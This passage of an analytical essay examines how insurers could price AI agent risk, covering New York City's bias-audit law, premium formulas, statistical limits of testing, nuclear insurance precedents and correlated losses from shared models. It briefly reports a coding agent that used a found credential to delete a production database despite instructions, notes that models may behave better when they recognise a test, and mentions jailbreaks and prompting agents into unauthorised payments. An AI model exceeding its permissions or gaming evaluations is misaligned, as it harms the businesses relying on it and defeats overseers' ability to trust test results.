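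Limited access is a separate obstacle, because an insurer can't price what the auditor wasn't allowed to examine. Partnership on AI reports that assurers often struggle to reach the systems, components and documents they need. It hopes customer demand for assured AI will give developers a reason to grant access, but thinks governments may have to act more directly. The problem is especially awkward for a company that rents its AI from someone else, because even if it welcomes an audit, it may be unable to show the auditor how the tool works.

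Buyers also have reason to doubt the auditors. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends professional standards, regular assessments of competence, public registers and disciplinary procedures, which suggests that much of this is still missing. Akerlof's problem applies to auditors as well as to the systems they audit. If clients can't tell a thorough auditor from a careless one, they will pay both the same, and the thorough auditor will struggle to cover its costs. Akerlof observed that a body that certifies quality has to be credible, and gave the example of schools that grade their students.

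Partnership on AI would also like assurers, including auditors, to carry insurance against their own professional mistakes once the insurance market is mature enough to sell it. Insurers may therefore have to cover auditors before they can rely on audits.

### New York City's required metric

New York City's Local Law 144 allows a partial test of these explanations because it combined a legal duty to audit with a common metric. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion in the city have had to obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the most selected group. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40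 of 100 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit results in the autumn of 2023. They searched as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, and the researchers checked their findings and contacted employers to catch omissions. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

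The rest were not necessarily breaking the law. It covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. One employer may therefore need an audit for software that another can use without one. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is violating the law or is exempt from it. Of 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One used such tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs in New York, so the law had some effect beyond the published audits.

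The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the search took place only months after the law took effect. But a lack of time doesn't seem to be the only reason audits were scarce. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to November 2024 and found 44 reports, containing 116 audits. They found audits for about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. More than 98 percent of the Fortune 500 use applicant-tracking software, although the law wouldn't cover all of it.

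In interviews for a companion study that Wright and colleagues describe, several audit firms said they had clients who paid for an audit and then withheld it. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers do this because publishing a ratio below 0.8 gives evidence to federal regulators and potential plaintiffs, while publishing nothing risks a city fine of at most $1,500 per violation per day. The maximum fine for a single violation lasting all year is $547,500. At the $100,000 audit cost used above, fines alone would justify an audit only if the employer saw at least an 18 percent chance of paying that full amount.

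If employers hide bad results, the published ones should look good. In the first study they did, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in the larger collection, Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of audits, so many employers did publish unfavourable numbers. Withholding therefore probably helps explain the small number of audits, though no one can say how much.

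The published ratios were also hard to compare, even though the city had fixed the formula. An impact ratio can't exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the rate of the most selected group, yet 54 percent of the audits contained a ratio above 1. This was generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Some auditors had no real applicant data, so they tested the tool on invented data, in some cases with scores from a random number generator. In 83 percent of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 percent of the ratios could fall below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that all these applicants belonged to the group being examined. If they instead resembled the applicants whose race and sex were known, the share was still 28 percent. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024)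 trace part of the difficulty to the law's rules, which leave auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### Two complaints in two years

The New York State Comptroller later examined how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when they rechecked that review. The city's 311 hotline misrouted 75 percent of the staff's test calls, which never reached the department. Hoodline (2026) reports that the department received two complaints about hiring tools during the period.

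Timko and Schmidt point out in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies had already published audits. The 17 potential problems therefore concern the quality of published audits, their posting and the auditors' independence. They do not cover employers that published no audit, who are the larger puzzle. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a firm that sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

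Enforcement may now be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes a department with a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a focus on algorithmic decisions. If many more audits appear over the next year or two while the metric stays the same, that would be good evidence that weak enforcement had been limiting publication.

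For now, New York's experience suggests that a common metric does little for an audit market when employers can decide that the law doesn't apply to them and rarely face a penalty. But it is a poor guide to what a common measure of loss would do. An insurer can't tell from an impact ratio of 0.7 how likely a lawsuit is or what it would cost. iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 in the first federal settlement over bias in hiring software, and that case concerned age, which the city's metric leaves out. New York's audits were also meant for job seekers, and an employer that published a bad one risked lawsuits and gained nothing. A company could give a loss estimate to its insurer in confidence, and might get a lower premium for a good one.

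### How the rival explanations compare

New York created a legal duty and most employers still published nothing, so the lack of a duty can't be the whole reason for low demand. An enforced duty might work much better.

Weak liability may be one reason for the low demand for both audits and insurance, but stronger liability wouldn't necessarily increase demand for audits. In New York, some employers seem to have kept their audits private for fear of being sued. The effect probably depends on whether an audit helps or hurts a company in court. Connecticut has tried to make audits help companies through a new law on hiring tools, which takes effect in October 2027. The law requires employers to notify candidates but not to commission bias audits. According to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), courts there may consider evidence of anti-bias testing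 when they judge a discrimination claim.

Poor access and doubts about auditors are harder to separate from the missing price as reasons for weak demand. Even an insurer with an excellent pricing method would be right to give no discount for an audit based on random numbers. Better pricing would therefore do little to attract buyers until insurers could trust the audits' findings.

The missing price seems likely to matter more for insurance than for audits. A company that pays a $20,000 premium would save $5,000 from a 25 percent discount, so it wouldn't buy a $100,000 audit just to lower its premium, even if insurers could price model risk perfectly. It might buy one because its customers or a regulator wanted it. For companies with very large premiums, or if audits became much cheaper, the discount could be enough to justify an audit. An insurer could test this by announcing in advance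 how much it would take off the premium for particular audit results. If the missing price is holding audits back, sales should rise mainly among companies with large premiums, whereas demand that comes from customers should depend much less on what a company pays for insurance.

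## Turning test results into an expected loss

An insurer that wants to announce discounts for particular audit results needs a formula in which those results have a place. Trout and colleagues offer a schematic one:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation factor) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the average cost of a failure, probability is the chance of a failure in each interaction, and exposure is the number of interactions in the policy year. Multiplying them gives the expected loss. Three other factors adjust this figure for the design of the system, the customer's line of business and the risk that many policyholders claim at once. The table shows where each input comes from, with invented values for one agent.

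| Input | Where it comes from | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Claims and incident data, with simulated attacks for the upper end | $20,000 per failure |
| Probability | Performance tests under ordinary conditions | 1 in 100,000 |
| Exposure | Usage records | 1 million interactions a year |
| System factor | The agent's design and safeguards | 1.2 |
| Sector factor | The line of business | 1.1 |
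| Accumulation factor | Models of shared failures | 1.3 |
| Profit margin | The insurer's own target | 15 percent |

This agent is expected to fail ten times a year, for an expected loss of $200,000. The three factors together raise that by about 72 percent, to $343,200, and the margin brings the premium to about $404,000. The expected loss ratio is about 50 percent. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives 40 to 60 percent as the usual target, so this looks like an ordinary insurance price. However, the formula has no separate term for the insurer's running costs. If those took another 30 percent of the premium, the premium would rise to $624,000 and the loss ratio would fall to 32 percent, which is low enough to lose customers to competitors.

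Exposure is probably the easiest input to improve. Insurers usually estimate it from a company's size or revenue, so a firm with one bot that summarises documents can look the same as a firm with agents serving customers in every product line. Trout and colleagues would rather count calls to the model, much as some car insurers collect driving data. Insurers can estimate severity from the losses caused by similar human mistakes, since a customer who loses money on bad financial advice has much the same claim whether an employee or an agent gave it. Red teaming, in which testers attack the agent, helps show how bad a failure could get, for example by testing whether someone can prompt the agent into making an unauthorised payment.

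The factors leave more to judgement. The system factor is meant for features that go with higher or lower risk, even if nobody can say by how much. But an insurer that has tested this agent has already measured the effect of its safeguards. If it then multiplies by 1.2 because the safeguards look weak, it may be charging for the same weakness twice. The same happens if the $20,000 comes from claims in financial services and the insurer adds a surcharge for financial services. Two insurers could therefore apply this formula to the same test report and quote quite different premiums. A common method also requires agreement on how to set the factors, which is harder than agreeing on the formula.

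An audit result also fits naturally into the system factor. According to Trout and colleagues, nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40 percent based on engineering reports, and cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25 percent for excellent security. If a good audit lowered the factor from 1.2 to 0.9, the premium would fall by about $101,000, roughly the cost of the audit in the earlier example.

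### What 30,000 clean tests are worth

So far the insurer has known the failure rate. Suppose instead that its only evidence is 30,000 tests without a failure. If the agent fails with probability p, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. That chance falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, or one in 10,000 for 30,000 tests. At that rate the agent would fail 100 times a year, the expected loss would be $2 million, and the premium about $4.0 million.

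| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Premium at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $40 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $4.0 million |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $404,000 |

The 5,835 tests behind the ElevenLabs policy are near the top of this table. Even if the company's agents had passed all of them, the bound would be about one in 1,900. If the tests were spread evenly over the 14 risk categories, the bound for each category would rise to about one in 140.

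A premium range from $404,000 to $4.0 million can easily prevent a sale. A company that is confident its agent fails once in 100,000 interactions expects to lose $200,000 a year, and it won't pay $4.0 million to insure against that loss. If an insurer charges $404,000 and the agent fails at the higher rate, the insurer will pay claims worth five times the premium. A price in between invites adverse selection, because it appeals most to companies that expect their agents to fail often.

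If the agent's policy had a $50 million limit, the lower premium would be 0.8 percent of the limit and the higher one 8 percent. Trout reports that premiums for technology errors and omissions cover are typically 0.3 to 3 percent of the limit. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6 to 10 percent for cover against AI catastrophes. At the higher premium, insuring a routine business agent would therefore cost about as much per dollar of cover as insuring against an AI catastrophe.

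An insurer that covers many agents can charge for the average failure rate rather than the worst plausible one, because some agents will turn out better than the bound. But when there are no failures to count, the average depends on what the insurer believed before the tests. If it began by treating every failure rate from zero to one as equally likely, its average after 30,000 clean tests is about one in 30,000, and the premium is $1.35 million. Another standard starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, halves the average rate and brings the premium to about $670,000. Both are respectable choices, and nothing in the test report favours one over the other. A shared convention would help here by removing a twofold difference in price that has nothing to do with the agent.

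More testing narrows the range slowly. An agent that fails once in 100,000 interactions has only a 5 percent chance of passing 300,000 tests without a failure, so the tester will probably see a few. But to measure that rate to within about 20 percent, the tester needs to see around 100 failures, which takes around 10 million tests, ten times the agent's yearly interactions. Frequent failures are much easier to price. The airline's refund agent gave five wrong answers in 1,000 tests, which puts its failure rate between about 0.16 and 1.2 percent.

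Ordinary use can reveal the agent's failure rate faster than further testing. The agent handles about 167,000 interactions in two months, so it should fail about 17 times if its rate is one in 10,000, but only once or twice if its rate is one in 100,000. If those failures come to light within the two months, an insurer willing to take a small loss could learn more from a short first policy than from another 30,000 tests.

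### Where the inputs go wrong

The 3/n bound assumes that the tests are independent and come from the same mix of situations as real use. Suppose 5 percent of real interactions are of a kind the testers never considered, such as customers who switch language halfway through a complaint, and the agent fails in one in 1,000 of those. That alone produces 50 failures a year and about $2.0 million of premium, and no number of clean tests on the other 95 percent would reveal it. Similarly, if the 30,000 tests are really 300 situations, each reworded 100 times, they may provide little more evidence than 300 independent tests, for which the bound is one in 100. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test.

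The agent can change during the policy year as well. Its developer may replace the underlying model, rewrite its instructions or connect it to new tools. Quarterly retests like those for AIUC-1 catch new faults, but their results can't necessarily be combined. Four rounds of 30,000 clean tests each on an unchanged agent would lower the bound to one in 40,000. If each round tests a substantially different version, the bound for the current version is still one in 10,000.

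Claims records go out of date for the same reason. An insurer would normally start with a limited policy, collect several years of losses and then refine its prices. Trout and colleagues expect this to work badly for AI agents, because the length of task that agents can complete alone has been doubling about every four months. Losses from an agent that answered questions may be a poor guide to losses from one that issues refunds. They therefore prefer tests of the current system to records of past losses. That seems right for estimating the probability of failure, but less so for severity, which depends on courts, contracts and customers that change more slowly than software.

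Severity is also hard to estimate. Public incident databases rarely if ever give the exact dollar cost of an incident, as Trout and colleagues point out. They also generally omit the number of interactions in which nothing went wrong, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. An insurer's own claims files do contain dollar amounts, but few insurers have many AI claims, and pooling claims across insurers raises other problems.

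Even a claim with a dollar figure may not help much with pricing. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at the company PocketOS in which a coding agent reportedly deleted the production database and its backups. The agent had instructions not to touch production, but it found a credential that gave it access. To learn from such a loss, an insurer has to reconstruct which instructions, documents, model version, tools and permissions the agent had at the time. Investigators using ordinary computer forensics look for an intruder, but there may be none here because the agent used valid credentials.

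Leung and colleagues propose scoring each use of AI from 0 to 3 on three points: whether technical controls limited what the system could do, whether surviving records can show what it did, and whether the company has insurance that would cover a resulting loss. The records matter most for pricing. Without them, the insurer knows that a customer lost, say, $300,000, but not whether the control an auditor had flagged was the one that failed. Even with hundreds of such claims, it could still be unable to estimate what a particular audit finding costs.

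### Losses that no test can reach

Very rare failures can add more to the expected loss than common ones. Suppose the agent also has a one-in-100-million chance, in each interaction, of causing a $50 million loss. Over a million interactions a year, that adds $500,000 to the annual expected loss, more than twice the cost of its ordinary failures. Showing that the rate is no higher would take 300 million tests without such a failure, and the tester would also have to recognise the start of a failure that can't fully happen in a test environment.

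Engineers in older industries model such events by breaking an accident into steps, estimating the probability of each step and multiplying the probabilities. Suppose 100 criminal groups each try ten ransomware attacks a year, an attack has five steps that each succeed 80 percent of the time, and a successful attack costs the victim $500,000. The overall chance of success is 0.8 to the fifth power, or 33 percent, and the expected damage is $164 million a year. If AI raises the success rate of each step to 90 percent, the overall chance rises to 59 percent and the expected damage nearly doubles, to $295 million.

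SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has developed the most detailed version of this approach for AI. Its *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) was an early trial that linked one test score to one risk factor. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), sets out the general procedure.

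Each of the nine models is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which others. Each model starts with an AI model's results on Cybench and BountyBench, two sets of hacking tasks. Experts use those results to estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds and the damage from a success. They give a range as well as a best guess. A computer then repeatedly draws values from these ranges and multiplies them, which produces a distribution of possible annual damage.

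The main constraint is the availability of experts. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies, each had to give about 50 estimates with reasons, then discuss them with the others and revise them. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts, and one human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

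In seven of the nine scenarios, access to the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage, with the largest increase for phishing. Damage rose again when the researchers assumed an AI that could complete every task they had selected from the two benchmarks. That assumption may now be more realistic than assuming late-2025 capabilities. Trout and colleagues note that in April 2026 Anthropic unveiled a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser.

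The size of the increase is much less certain than its direction. In the ransomware scenario, for which the researchers had answers from both human experts and a language model, the experts' estimate of the increase could be more than ten times the model's. Their probabilities differed by less than 6 percent on average, but the model's figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. Such gaps grow when the quantities are multiplied. If three quantities are each 70 percent too low, their product is too low by a factor of 37.

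The human estimates were also heavily skewed. The average was above the middle half of the simulated results, so at least three quarters of the outcomes were below average and a few enormous ones accounted for much of the expected damage. An insurer would have to base its premium on these rare outcomes, which the experts knew least about. Better testing of AI models would not be enough to fix this, because all four factors contributed to the uncertainty and tests give little information about how many criminals there are.

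In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The simulated experts said that current tools might hinder a skilled attacker, which is possible. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the ones they started with, which lowers the average even if nothing else changes. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They publish them so that other experts can see where they disagree, which is reasonable for a first attempt.

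In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) apply the same method to the limits that AI developers set on dangerous capabilities. They multiply the number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion. If an AI model increased the number of attacks by 1 percent and changed nothing else, the added harm would be about $5 billion a year, with a range of $1 billion to $10 billion, before allowing for uncertainty about the 1 percent.

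They also multiply the result by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for access through a public interface, lower for access limited to approved users, and can be higher for a model that anyone can download and modify, so two models with identical test scores can carry very different risks. Anterola and colleagues chose the release factors, attack volumes and success rates themselves, as illustrations. They found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any number.

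A liability insurer would still have to convert such figures into claims. The figures cover harm to everyone the attackers hit, whereas the insurer pays only the part for which a court holds its customer responsible, up to the policy limit. Regulators face a different problem, because developers have said little about how much risk they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 companies, and all scored below 25 percent on defining this level.

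### Did nuclear insurers know better?

Nuclear power is the best-known case of insurers pricing a catastrophe with almost no losses to learn from. Trout writes that their premiums implied about one serious accident per 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), while the official estimate was one per 20,000, and that the insurers proved more accurate. If so, insurers might be able to price AI risk without much data.

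The figure of one in 400 comes from *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, a 1981 report by Chernick, Fairley and colleagues for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. No insurer had published such a probability, so they worked backwards from premiums. They started with the lowest annual premium for property insurance, $1 million per reactor, and took off 30 percent for expenses. They then attributed 75 percent of the remainder to the largest accidents and divided by the $300 million maximum payout, which gives one in 571. The highest premium, $1.75 million, gives one in 327. After adjusting for investment income and refunds, and repeating the calculation for liability insurance, they settled on about one in 400, with extremes of one in 750 and one in 200.

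These were premiums for 1981, two years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By then large American reactors had run for 416 reactor-years with one such accident. The insurers may simply have been charging for the accident they had just seen, so the figure is poor evidence of foresight.

Premiums from before the Three Mile Island accident are a better test. Wood's *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* uses figures that Herbert Denenberg, a former insurance commissioner of Pennsylvania, presented in 1973 at a licensing hearing for the plant. Liability claims from the accident settled for $25 million. For losses of about that size, the 1973 premiums implied one accident every 1,060 reactor-years.

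| Source of the estimate | Kind of accident | Reactor-years per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Premiums in 1973 | Liability claims of about $25 million | 1,060 |
| Official study, 1975 | Liability claims of about $25 million | 33,000 |
| Experience up to the accident | Liability claims of about $25 million | 500 |
| Premiums in 1981 | Accident that closes the reactor for good | 400 |
| Official study, 1975 | Core melt | 20,000 |
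| Experience up to 1981, large reactors | Accident that closes the reactor for good | 416 |

The 1973 premiums understated the risk by a factor of about two, and the official study understated it by a factor of 66. This comparison supports Trout's conclusion better than the figure of one in 400 does, but it still rests on a single accident. One event in 500 reactor-years is compatible with any true rate from about one in 90 to one in 20,000, so it can barely rule out the official estimate for core melts and cannot confirm the insurers' figure. Trout also cites a 1992 Nuclear Regulatory Commission study of a longer record. Chernick and colleagues warned that their figures and the official ones were not strictly comparable.

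A premium also reflects more than the probability of a loss. Wood points out that the calculation assumes insurers earn normal profits and charge nothing extra for bearing risk. For cover above $40 million, Denenberg's method gave a probability of one in 1,700. But the rate was exactly $1,000 per million dollars of cover, and the general manager of the insurance pools had said that no company would tie up its money for less. That figure may therefore reflect a minimum price more than anyone's view of reactor safety.

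The official study probably went wrong because it relied on a list of events that could start an accident, following each one through a tree of possible outcomes. As Wood explains, nobody can be sure that such a list is complete, and every omission makes the total too low. SaferAI's scenarios have the same weakness. An insurer that adds a generous charge for uncertainty gets some protection against causes nobody has thought of.

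That protection fails when insurers don't notice a risk. Trout recounts that before September 11, 2001, American insurers typically covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Silent coverage of AI leaves insurers in a similar position.

Nuclear insurers also had advantages that AI insurers lack. They covered a few dozen reactors whose designs changed slowly, and they limited what they would pay. Their inspectors visited each site and gave it an engineering rating that could add a surcharge to the premium. According to Trout, those ratings correlate with the safety regulator's reports and the industry's safety index. Inspectors could apparently tell safer plants from more dangerous ones even though almost no plant had produced a large claim. An AI insurer could likewise use audits to rank customers before it can say exactly what each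 one will cost.

Some nuclear insurers didn't have to guess the right price in advance. Nuclear Mutual Limited, which power companies owned, could charge its members up to 14 times their annual premium after an accident, and it refunded money it didn't need for losses. The insurer of the agent with 30,000 clean tests could likewise charge $404,000 at the start and collect more if failures came faster than one in 100,000. It would detect frequent failures within a few months. But after a rare catastrophe, the customer would owe the extra premium when it was least able to pay.

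## Losses that strike many policyholders at once

An insurer can pay for one customer's catastrophe because most of its other customers make no large claim that year. It can't if a single fault causes hundreds of them to claim at once. Even an insurer that knew every AI agent's expected loss exactly could run out of money, because expected losses don't measure whether the agents tend to fail at the same time.

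### Why more policies stop helping

Suppose an insurer has n policies of equal size. The loss on each has a standard deviation of σ, which measures how far a year's loss typically is from the average. Each pair of policies has a correlation of ρ, which is zero if one customer's loss tells the insurer nothing about another's and one if the two always move together. The variance of the total loss is nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ², the sum of the policies' own variances and the covariances between them. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average loss per policy:

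σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Only the second term shrinks as the insurer adds customers. With 1,000 uncorrelated policies, the standard deviation of the average is about 0.032σ. If ρ is 0.05, it is about 0.226σ, roughly seven times as high. The insurer is then no better diversified than one with 20 independent policies, and growing to a million policies would only lower the figure to 0.224σ.

Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 2 percent chance a year of a $10 million claim, so the expected annual loss is $200,000 per policy. The insurer wants enough capital to survive a loss that happens only once in 200 years. The table compares three invented cases.

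| | Independent failures | One shared model | Three models, a third of customers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected claims a year | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Claims in the one-in-200-year loss | 32 | 330 | 130 |
| Capital beyond expected losses | $120 million | $3.1 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Yearly cost per policy, if capital costs 10 percent | $12,000 | $310,000 | $110,000 |

In the second case, all the companies use the same foundation model. In most years 1.7 percent of them claim, but in one year out of 100 a fault in the model leads a third of them to claim. Each company still has a 2 percent chance of a claim, and ρ is about 0.05. The premium before expenses and profit rises from $212,000 to $510,000, even though a perfect test of each agent would give the same score in both cases. The accumulation factor in the premium formula would have to be about 2.4, not the 1.3 assumed earlier.

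Correlation alone also understates the danger. An insurer that knew ρ was 0.05 but assumed that total losses followed a bell curve would prepare for about 100 claims, not 330. *Insurance portfolio simulation with a quantum circuit* (2026) gives the example of home and motor losses, which may be only modestly correlated on average, even though a hurricane or hailstorm causes large losses in both. Regulators therefore set capital requirements using measures of the worst outcomes, such as tail value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst few percent of years. Selling more policies may not solve the problem. *Index insurance under demand and solvency constraints* (2025), which deals mainly with climate risk, assumes that the cost of such an episode grows in proportion to the number of policies.

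Statisticians have good methods for modelling joint losses, but the methods need data. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) describes the methods as mature and calibration as the open problem. Raising the correlation ρ from 0.01 to 0.05 more than doubles the standard deviation in the 1,000-policy example, and AI insurers have little claims experience for judging which value is closer to the truth.

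Two insurers might agree on an airline's expected loss and still have good reason to quote different premiums. An insurer whose other customers use different models could charge close to $212,000, while one whose customers nearly all share the airline's model might need to charge $510,000. A common risk measure could give both insurers the same starting point, but each would still have to work out how much risk the airline adds to its own portfolio.

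### Where the correlation comes from

The most obvious source of simultaneous losses is policyholders' reliance on the same few model providers. According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80 percent of enterprise use of foundation models. A provider can change many customers' risks at once by updating or retiring a model they depend on. In 2025, for example, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because many users found it sycophantic.

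Trout and colleagues point out that most developers keep a backup model from another provider. This should help a lot in an outage, but probably less when a model keeps running and gives plausible wrong answers, because the developer then has no signal to switch.

Different models may also make the same mistakes. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) describes a November study by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen that distinguishes concentration risk, which comes from common suppliers, from correlation risk, in which separate systems err alike because they have similar training data or decision logic. If so, the three-model case in the table is too optimistic, since it assumes that the models fail independently. The study draws on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, and did not measure how often such failures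 happen. (Insurers that use the same model in their own calculations may also share its errors, as *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) warns, but that is a separate problem from customers' shared losses.)

The software around the models also links policyholders' losses. Three cloud companies supply roughly 60 percent of the computing, storage and networking that agents run on. Researchers found a flaw that could have leaked customer data from every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce product. They have also found jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) that work on many models. An insurer might therefore give hundreds of customers a discount for the same safeguard and see it fail for all of them on the same day. But so far researchers have found most such flaws before criminals exploited them at scale, and developers replace AI software so often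 that a flaw may not last long.

Agents can also cause losses by interacting with each other. In 2023, users coaxed Microsoft's Bing chatbot into an "evil" persona and posted the results online. Bing then picked up those posts in later conversations, which made the persona easier to bring out. Trading algorithms have produced market crashes through similar feedback. A tester who examines each agent separately could pass them all and miss this kind of failure.

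A court ruling can raise losses for many policyholders at once, even without a technical fault. If one appellate ruling made companies liable for their agents' statements, expected losses would rise for customers of every provider, so an insurer could not protect itself by spreading its customers across models. Trout and colleagues write that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring parts of the US liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s.

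One event may also lead to claims under several kinds of policy. Swiss Re Institute, the research arm of a large reinsurer, warns that reliance on a few cloud and AI providers could cause losses to accumulate across cyber, liability and business interruption insurance, as Global Reinsurance reports. An insurer that limits its AI policies may therefore still pay for such a provider's failure through silent coverage in its other policies.

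None of this has yet caused a disaster for insurers. Trout and colleagues think accumulation risk from AI is low for now, or manageable through exclusions, but expect that to change quickly as companies depend more on a few providers.

### Excluding failures of the underlying model

In the shared-model case above, the rare fault accounts for only about 16 percent of the expected loss but more than 95 percent of the capital. An insurer that excludes this fault can charge much less and still cover most losses in an ordinary year. Trout and colleagues recommend such exclusions and low limits for now, because no single customer can control what happens at its model provider.

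The wording of the exclusion matters a great deal to the buyer. Trout and colleagues include invented answers among the upstream failures to exclude, but an invented refund policy is one of the most likely reasons for the airline to claim. Excluding every error that began in the foundation model would remove cover for many isolated mistakes that pose no accumulation risk. It would make more sense to exclude only faults that affect many of the provider's customers at once, as some insurers already do for large outages.

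Even a well-written exclusion is hard to apply. Suppose the airline's agent promises a refund that doesn't exist. The foundation model may have invented it, the agent may have retrieved an outdated document, or the airline's instructions may have pushed the agent too hard to satisfy the customer. A claims adjuster would need to review the agent's records, rerun the prompt on the bare model and check any data used to customise the model. Without good logs, the adjuster can't reliably tell where the failure began. Depending on who has to prove the cause, the insurer may have to pay for losses it meant to exclude, or the policyholder may lose cover it thought it had.

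Such an investigation could easily cost more than a C$812 refund claim. But if thousands of similar claims arrive in the same week, the insurer could investigate a sample to find out whether they have a common cause. An audit that checks whether a company keeps the right logs would help with this, even if it didn't measure how often the agent fails.

The parties must also agree on what counts as one loss. Billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. The same question applies to the airline's 50 refund claims a year, which cost C$40,600 in total. If each claim is a separate loss, the C$1,000 deductible applies to each and the insurer pays nothing. If a single bad document caused all 50 and the contract treats them as one loss, the insurer pays C$39,600.

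### What private insurers can carry

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to provide limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than $50 billion and almost none for larger ones. They compare the smaller catastrophes to the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty security update cost the US tens of billions of dollars. The larger ones include AI-assisted bioterrorism and the loss of human control over an AI system. For comparison, they put US losses at about $150 billion for the September 11 attacks and $20 trillion for the COVID-19 pandemic.

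The $50 billion figure is best read as a rough guide to how much insurers can bear. Losses could reach it without a very large market, because 1,000 policies at today's highest limit of $50 million would cost insurers $50 billion if they all paid in full.

Leung and colleagues argue that losses from a foundation-model failure have no upper bound, because the number of companies using each model keeps growing. Policy limits cap what an insurer owes, but affordability seems to be the harder constraint, because Leung and colleagues expect a premium covering the worst correlated loss to exceed what any customer would plausibly pay. They found no public product that covers losses accumulating across insurers' customers.

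One proposal for larger losses is a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, in which the leading AI developers would cover each other. The nuclear industry has one. Members would have good reason to inspect one another and fund safety research, as nuclear operators do. But a mutual with five members would diversify poorly. Even if their losses were independent, the standard deviation of the average loss would be 0.45σ, twice that of the 1,000 correlated policies above. A mutual therefore looks more promising for enforcing safety standards than for spreading losses.

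Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from investors, who earn high interest but lose some or all of their capital if a defined event, called the trigger, happens. This cover is expensive because investors put up the full amount in advance, and the bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover. Leung and colleagues see no accepted trigger for AI. A bond triggered by a 12-hour outage at a provider might pay when customers had lost little, and pay nothing when a model ran normally but gave harmful advice for a month.

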